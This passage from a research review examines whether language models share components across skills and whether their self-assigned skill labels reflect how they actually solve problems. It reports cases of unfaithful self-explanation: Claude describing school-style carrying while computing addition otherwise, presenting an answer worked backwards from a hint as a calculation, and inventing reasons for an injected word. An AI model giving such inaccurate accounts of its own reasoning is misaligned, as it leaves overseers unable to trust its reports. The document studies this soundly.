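| Number comparison and previous token | 0.68 | 0.09–0.18 |
| Number comparison and induction | 0.13 | 0.05–0.15 |
| Number comparison and in-context learning | 0.11 | 0.05–0.12 |

The pattern is what we would expect if complex skills contain simple ones, and the number-comparison control shows that the method doesn't find high overlap everywhere. But the earlier methods find little overlap in the same model, so the conclusion depends heavily on the method.

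It is also unclear what the figures measure. Chen, Yang and colleagues interpret 0.74 to mean that 74% of the induction paths are also previous-token paths. But they count 466 induction paths and 325 previous-token paths, so the share can be at most 325/466, or 70%. For in-context learning the limit is 55%, well below the 0.81 in the table. The figures could instead be shares of the simpler skill's paths, which would make more sense as a measure of how much of the simpler skill is contained in the more complex one.

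The researchers also deleted paths and checked whether the model's predictions changed. After they deleted the previous-token paths, the model kept its original prediction on only 8% of induction texts, compared with 29% after they deleted 500 random paths. This drop doesn't by itself show that induction depends on the simpler skill, because deleting any skill's paths broke every skill they tested, with at most 8% of predictions unchanged for each. Deleting the induction paths, for example, left none of the previous-token predictions intact.

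Containment would explain some of this, because deleting all the induction paths also deletes the previous-token paths among them. A better test would delete only the induction paths that the previous-token skill does not use. If induction then failed and the previous-token skill survived, that would be good evidence of containment. Another problem is that the researchers had already removed every connection the model could do without, so further deletions were bound to do a lot of damage. Even 50 random deletions changed the prediction on about 40% to 50% of texts.

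Even a perfect result would show only that a finished model uses the previous-token skill for induction. It would not show that training on the simpler skill helps a model learn induction with less training.

### How much overlap is a lot?

Other studies compare the circuits for two tasks directly. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) did this for two tasks. In the first, the model completes a sentence like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the name that appears only once. In the second, it gives the colour of one object from a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads and worked in largely the same way. This is good evidence that models can reuse components for tasks that look different.

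But how much machinery two skills seem to share depends on how finely one divides the model. Researchers often measure overlap by dividing the number of components two circuits share by the total number of distinct components in the two, so 1 means the circuits are identical. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), one method gave an overlap of at least 0.62 for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models, and its circuits for Boolean logic and for the task with people's names were identical. For individual neurons, however, the overlap was at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except two closely related sets of science questions.

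Shared format is a confound here too. In the same study, multiple-choice tasks on different subjects had high overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on one task also affected another, but both tasks required a yes-or-no answer. The researchers note that they can't tell shared reasoning from shared processing of the answer. Finding common components therefore doesn't by itself rule out the format explanation, because those components may be the ones that handle the format.

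Low overlap is also hard to interpret, because circuits with different connections can do the same job. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found a median overlap of 0.11 between the connections in different tasks' circuits, and whether this is more than chance depends on how a random circuit is defined. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a misleading noun stood between the subject and the verb. Circuits from different groups of prompts had different connections, but so did circuits from different samples of the same group. The connections specific to one group also worked well on the others.

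### Heads that a model keeps using

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers trained a model on strings of brackets before training it on English. The strings used 64 kinds of bracket, and every opening bracket had a closing partner, though pairs could cross, as in ([)]. English also has words that depend on each other at a distance, so the researchers expected training on brackets to help the model learn English.

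After 500 steps on brackets and 10,000 on web text, a model with 160 million parameters had a lower loss on English than one without the bracket training. The bracket steps also lowered the loss more than 500 extra steps of English did. A model with 1 billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss, with 1.10 billion in total, including the bracket tokens, compared with 1.63 billion of English alone.

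Brackets share no words with English, so shared vocabulary can't explain the benefit. Starting with random strings raised the loss, so not just any data helps. Strings that copied the short-range statistics of the bracket strings without their pairing rule helped less than the real ones, so those statistics don't fully explain the benefit either.

Before the 160-million-parameter model saw any English, Hu and colleagues identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After training the model on English, they disabled the other half. With only the bracket heads active, it did better on English, both in overall loss and on a test of grammar, than with a random half of its heads. It did poorly with only the heads that had not mattered for brackets.

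This shows that heads the model used for brackets remained important after it learned English, as one would expect if it had reused them. But the experiment doesn't show that the damage was selective, because it has no example of an unrelated skill that survived. Alternatively, bracket training may have developed some heads more than others, and English training may have kept building on the most developed ones, regardless of what they computed. One could check this by selecting heads after training on random strings, which didn't help with English, and seeing whether those heads remain just as important after English training.

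One of their results also shows that training on one skill can improve another that relies mostly on different components. Bracket training improved the model's judgement of both word forms and sentence structure. But when only the bracket heads remained, performance fell much more on word forms than on sentence structure, so judging word forms seems to depend mostly on other heads.

Training on brackets worked best when it took up about 5% of the steps, and much longer bracket training hurt. The equal mixture in the definition of an edge would therefore probably have hidden the benefit.

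*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trained a model on different material, patterns of cells that change according to fixed rules, and this also helped with language. To find out which parts of the model carried the benefit, the researchers reset some of its parameters to random values before the language training. Resetting the attention parameters did the most harm. Before learning any language, the model also had 22 times as many heads that match repeated patterns, one ingredient of induction, as a randomly initialised model. This count doesn't show that the model later used those heads for language.

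### Overlap and transfer measured together

If shared components explain transfer, skills that share more components should transfer more to each other. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on 13 models in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave each model the same sums in digits and in words, such as "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two". For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP units that most influenced the model's answer and compared them with the top 1% for digits.

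| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digits | Correlation of overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlaps are small but above chance, since two random sets of 1% would overlap by only about 0.005. Models that used more of their digit units for sums in words tended to get more of those sums right. The same held for individual sums within most models. When a model made little use of its digit units, it almost always got the answer wrong.

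This fits the idea that the models solve sums in words with machinery for sums in digits. However, some models may simply be better at both Spanish and arithmetic, and have more orderly circuits as a result. The study shows that overlap predicts how well a finished model generalises. De Varda and colleagues didn't train any model on digits and measure the effect on words, so the study doesn't show whether overlap also predicts how much training on one skill will help another.

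Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They used four models and six datasets, two each for judging sentiment, answering questions and translating from English to French. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset, tested it on the others, and compared the 400 most important connections for each pair.

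If overlap were a sign of helpful transfer, more of it should have gone with better results. Between different kinds of task, the opposite happened. Fine-tuning on one usually made the model worse at the other, and the damage tended to be greater where the overlap was greater. Between two datasets of the same kind, fine-tuning on one improved performance on the other in 23 of 24 cases, although the overlap was often not much higher. These are two examples from Llama-3.2-1B:

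| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Overlap | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (SQuAD) | Questions (CoQA) | 30.75% | +198% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | Translation (Tatoeba) | 34.25% | −99% |

Shared components can therefore also do harm, because if two tasks need the same component to do different things, training on one will spoil it for the other. Li, Sen and colleagues tested this by freezing the shared components during fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved performance on the second task by 2% to 84% for every model and task pair they tried. However, they did not test freezing an equal number of other components, which might also have limited the damage.

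The experiment is a poor match for prerequisites in one respect, because nobody would expect judging film reviews to prepare a model for translating into French. But it shows that a developer can't infer a helpful edge from overlap alone, without also knowing whether both skills require the shared components to do the same thing. A better test would take pairs of skills with measured edges, match them for answer format, and check whether overlap predicts the edges better than text similarity does. This would be fairly easy on LEGO, since the models are small and all the skills have the same format.

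### A common order of learning

If some skills depend on others, different models might learn them in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). They tested it with 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 tasks that combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They gave these tasks to copies of models saved during training, from four families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model's accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold.

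The order was very similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, and then translation and harder combinations. The agreement was much weaker when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score.

We would expect a common order if skills build on one another, but also if some tasks are simply harder or rarer in web text. Combined tasks are harder than their parts almost by definition, so they should usually come later even if the model learns them separately. In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it came before one of them, and in three before both. The count of 54 may also overstate the evidence that skills build on one another, because it includes ties and because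 the researchers place tasks that a model never learns at the end of the order.

They also looked for this order in the models' internal activity. For each task, they averaged the activity just before the model gave a correct answer to get a vector (a list of numbers). They then left out one combined task at a time and predicted its learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. Across models, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84 on 26 combined tasks.

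This R² is a squared correlation, so it can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape, even if the predicted accuracy is consistently too high or too low. Most learning curves rise, and two rising curves will often correlate well. Using the average curve of all the other tasks as a baseline would show how much the vectors improve the predictions. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error in accuracy grew by 13.5 percentage points. Much of the information therefore came from other combined tasks rather than from the simple ones.

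The study is observational. The researchers didn't remove a simple task from any model's training data to see whether the combined task became harder to learn, or disable the model components used for one task to see whether another failed. They acknowledge that their dependencies describe how they designed the tasks, not "the model's internal primitives".

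## Whether a skill label describes how the model solves the problem

It is slow work to look for a model's skills among its components, and the results depend heavily on the method. Didolkar and colleagues tried simply asking the model. The argument that GPT-4's labels tell us about its own reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. GPT-4 can name the skill that a maths problem needs.
2. Solved problems chosen by that name raise its accuracy.
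3. So the name refers to a skill that GPT-4 uses to solve the problem.

Even if a skill label helps a model solve a problem, it doesn't follow that the label describes how the model solves it, because the label might describe only the problem. Similarly, a pupil who uses a textbook's index to find the pages on percentages may do better on the exercises, but the index contains no information about how the pupil works out a percentage.

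### What better exemplars can show

In these experiments, the label only determines which solved problems go into the prompt. If we renamed `percentage_calculation` to `group_7` after sorting the problems, GPT-4 would get the same score, so the gain in accuracy shows only that GPT-4 groups problems usefully.

Skill labels may group problems usefully without describing how the model solves them. For example, GPT-4 might solve the problem about chickens and cows with equations on one run and without them on the next. A label that describes its method should then change too, but the procedure doesn't tie the label to the method GPT-4 then uses.

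In *SKILL2STEER* (2026), describing the wrong skill improved accuracy about as much as describing the right one. The method turns a written description of a skill into small changes to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Accuracy on single-hop questions was 46.6% with a description of the right skill and 47.9% with a description of a skill from a different kind of task. Random changes did not help, so the descriptions did something useful, but the gain in accuracy does not show that the model used the skill described.

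GPT-4's labels do somewhat better on a similar test. On MATH, exemplars matched by skill worked better than exemplars matched by topic, though perhaps only because the skill-matched ones were more like the new problem.

GPT-4's labels also helped Mixtral. This may be because the two models have similar skills inside them, or because both learned from much of the same human writing, including textbooks that sort maths problems under these names. The same examples would presumably also help a pupil, who shares no components with either model.

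A model can still classify problems by more than their wording. In a 1981 experiment, Chi and colleagues found that physics experts sort problems by underlying principles, such as conservation of energy, while novices sort them by surface features, such as inclined planes. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) gave 60 exam questions to GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, with Chi's instruction to sort them by similarity of solution. The model sorted them by topic and solution rather than by surface features.

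The kind of label may also matter. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares similarity in topic with similarity in reasoning approach by varying one while holding out the other. If its title is right, sharing a topic label like `number_theory` matters less than sharing a reasoning approach when a model learns from worked solutions.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

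Addition is the clearest case in which a model's explanation doesn't seem to match the method it uses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59 and then to explain how it got the answer. Its explanation was the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

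Inside the model, the researchers found two pathways that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The researchers found the same pathways in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, so Claude had not switched to carrying there.

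Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. The model learned to add because correct sums improved its predictions, but it learned to explain addition by imitating people's descriptions of how they add in its training text. Training didn't require the explanation to match the model's own method.

The label `addition` would still be correct for this problem, but only because it covers any method that reliably produces 95. A label that described the method would be more specific, such as `carrying`, and Claude's account was wrong at that level of detail. Most of GPT-4's labels also don't specify a method. For example, `circular_permutation_combinatorics` fits the problem of seating politicians at a round table no matter how the model counts the arrangements.

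Other researchers have found different methods of addition, none of them the school method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three mid-sized models and propose that they represent numbers on a helix and add by rotation. For example, on a clock face with ten hours, each hour is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

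Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models use a shortcut to handle carries by looking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 253, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits add up to 9, so whether the tens carry depends on the ones digits. A model that looks only one digit ahead can't tell whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. The shortcut works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for adding more. The label `addition` would not help a developer predict these failures.

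### How the researchers traced the calculation

A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one tends to take part in many unrelated computations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, using the method from their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The substitute consists of 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 9.

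For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They drop the small contributions and group related features by hand to produce a diagram of how the substitute reaches its answer. To check whether the original model works the same way, they suppress or swap features in it and see whether its output changes as the diagram predicts. For example, Claude gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento.

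The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The substitute reproduces the original imperfectly, and it takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. Any pathway the substitute missed would not appear in the diagram, so we can't rule out that Claude also does some carrying, although the two pathways can produce the answer without it.

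The tracing also showed that Claude uses the same addition skill for sums and for academic references, which a person or a model labeling the texts would almost certainly put in different groups. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a list of references, at the point where Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

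Models sometimes describe their methods accurately. In one written solution, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 and said it computed the square root of 64, and the diagram indicates that it did. In another, it had to work with the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and the prompt included an answer that a person had supposedly worked out by hand. Claude worked backwards from that answer and presented the result as a calculation. A reader could not have told from the text alone which solution described what Claude actually did.

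### Can models report their own internal states?

One false explanation doesn't show that models have no access to their own processing. In the addition case, researchers had to work out what the model was doing before they could check its report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoided this problem by putting a known concept into the model's activations and asking the model about it.

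Lindsey represented the word "dust", for instance, by recording the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it said yes, identified the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model that has just written about dust for no apparent reason could work out the answer from its own text.

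Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions, so they didn't simply make the model more inclined to say yes. When the prompt invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of the injections. This makes it less likely that the model said yes only so that it could mention the word.

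In most trials the model failed, sometimes strangely. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey also inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word and to give a reason. Its answer did depend on its internal state, but it made up the reason.

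Models also have some control over their activations. Lindsey told them to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it.

Other experiments support the basic finding but limit what it shows. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and attribute the ability mostly to the training that turns a model into an assistant. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts, and the model could identify some that it had never seen in training. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept. The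 models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words like "apple".

This limitation is serious for skill labels. A model that can detect something unusual but has to guess what it is can't give us a catalogue of its skills. A model trained on textbooks could also guess very well. It would label a percentage problem `percentages`, and we would have no way to distinguish that guess from a real report.

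Lindsey proposes four requirements for a model's report about its own state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, which Lindsey's experiments don't show directly. For skill labels, the causal requirement is the most useful to test. We could test it by changing the model's method without changing the problem and checking whether the label changes too. The experiments with exemplars can't show this, because they never change the method independently of the prompt.

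### Looking for skills in the activations

If labels describe skills that a model uses, problems with the same label should have something in common in the model's activations. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over each of 50,000 maths examples and calculated the directions along which the averages differed most. They compared these directions with human labels, and used GPT-5 to describe the examples at the two ends of each direction.

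In Llama3-8B, the main direction ran from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about discrete maths, such as graphs. In Qwen2.5-3B, it ran from symbolic calculus to proofs about strategies in combinatorial games. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two models organise skills differently. However, combinatorial games are part of discrete maths, so GPT-5's descriptions may exaggerate the difference.

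Human labels matched these directions only partly. Some subjects, such as number theory and calculus, were fairly well separated along the second direction, which runs from numerical solutions to theoretical derivations. But the subjects were mixed together along the main direction, which runs from symbolic derivations to analysis in words and accounts for the most variation inside the model.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the examples could explain their results. Clusters based on text embeddings had no clear structure, and training Llama on any one of them beat random selection by less than 1 point on average. So the activations contain useful information that these embeddings missed, but it need not be about skills in the ordinary sense. For example, another of Llama's directions ran from short arithmetic answers to long rigorous proofs, which is partly a difference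 in length and style.

They then pushed Llama's activations along the main direction while it solved problems. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 71.0% to 75.8%. Pushing in the opposite direction also raised the share, to 74.2%. If the direction represented a skill the problems need, we would expect the opposite push to lower it. Kang and colleagues measured the accuracy and uncertainty of the model's answers but don't report whether the solutions became more symbolic, so we can't tell whether the model's method changed.

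Even a skill as simple as arithmetic may not have a single representation. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) found that bare equations occupied a separate region of activation space from ordinary text, but word problems that required arithmetic fell outside that region. The paper suggests that a model has many arithmetic regions for different formats. Still, two problems that are far apart in activation space because of their format can use some of the same components, as in de Varda and colleagues' study of sums written in digits and in words.

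A model might also represent its knowledge separately from what it will output. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, on maths problems that may or may not have a solution. Some probes read the model's knowledge that a problem was solvable, and others read what its output would state about solvability. Both kinds performed well above chance, but they relied on distinct directions in the activations. A model could likewise represent the name of a skill separately from the use of that skill. If so, a probe that finds the label `percentages` in the activations might have found only what the model is about to output.

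### Changing the operation inside a model

The best evidence that a model represents a skill independently of wording, and uses that representation to solve the problem, comes from very simple problems. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) generated 3,600 one- and two-step word problems and had models answer them without writing out their reasoning.

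Some of the problems differed in little more than a verb. If someone has 5 apples and buys 3, changing "buys" to "eats" changes the answer from 8 to 2. The researchers ran Llama-3 8B on both problems and copied its activations at the last token, one layer at a time, from one run into the other. This procedure, called activation patching, shows at which layers the difference between "buys" and "eats" affects the answer. The choice of operation appeared at layers 13 and 14, the numbers appeared at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation took place mainly from layer 18.

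They then patched between problems that differed in both the operation and the numbers. If one problem required 5 + 3 and the other 11 − 7, copying activations from the first into the second at layer 13 or 14 made the answer 18 more probable. This is the result of applying the first problem's addition to the second problem's numbers (11 + 7).

The operation also carried over between problems with different wording. When the researchers took activations from a problem about x − y, which contains no numbers, and put them into one that requires 5 + 3, the model's preferred answer changed from 8 to 2. The results were nearly identical whether the two problems had similar wording or came from unrelated templates, so text similarity can't explain them. The change in the answer also shows that the model was using its representation of the operation.

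At the same layers, the activations began to favor tokens such as "+" and "add", although the model was about to output a number. In this case, the state that determines the method contains something close to a skill name. This is the strongest evidence here that labels can describe how a model solves a problem.

But it supports that view only for the four basic operations, and many of GPT-4's labels are for much more complicated skills. Longer solutions also involve many written steps, and a model could choose a new method at any of them. We also can't infer how a model carries out an operation from knowing which one it chose, since Claude's two pathways and the school method both start from the decision to add. Cheng, Cao and colleagues didn't ask the patched model to name the operation, so we don't know whether its label would have changed along with its answer.

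### A test with three problems

A decisive test needs two problems that are alike in wording but need different skills, and two that are unlike in wording but need the same skill. Three problems are enough:

- **Coat, forwards:** A coat costs $80 before a 20% discount. What does it cost after the discount?
- **Coat, backwards:** A coat costs $80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before the discount?
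- **Tank, backwards:** A tank has lost 25% of its water and now holds 90 litres. How much did it hold at first?

The answers are $64, $100 and 120 litres. A model that labels by skill should give the two backwards problems the same label and the forwards problem a different one. A real experiment would need many such sets and a strict rule for when two problems need the same skill. *IsoSci* (2026), a collection of paired science problems, has such a rule. The problems in a pair must come from different fields and share no required knowledge, and replacing each piece of knowledge in one solution with its counterpart must give the other solution.

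Correct labels would show only that the model can classify problems. The next step is to copy the activations thought to represent the method from the tank problem into the forwards coat problem. If they represent working backwards from a percentage, the model should divide $80 by 0.8 and answer $100. An answer of 120 would mean that the copied activations also carried the tank's numbers. As a control, copying activations from another forwards problem should leave the answer at $64.

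Finally, one would ask the model to label the forwards coat problem under the same patch. There are three informative results:

| Answer | Label | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| changes to $100 | changes to working backwards | the label depends on the state that determines the method |
| changes to $100 | stays the same | the label describes the problem's text |
| stays at $64 | changes to working backwards | the model names skills using a state that it doesn't use to solve the problem |

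The main difficulty is that a model may hold the relevant information at different tokens or layers when it names a skill than when it solves a problem. Researchers would have to find the right place for each task separately. Otherwise, an unchanged label might only mean that they had patched the wrong place. The test also requires access to the model's activations, so outside researchers could run it on Llama or Qwen but not on GPT-4. Researchers could start with addition and subtraction, where the patches already work, and ask the patched model which operation the problem needs.
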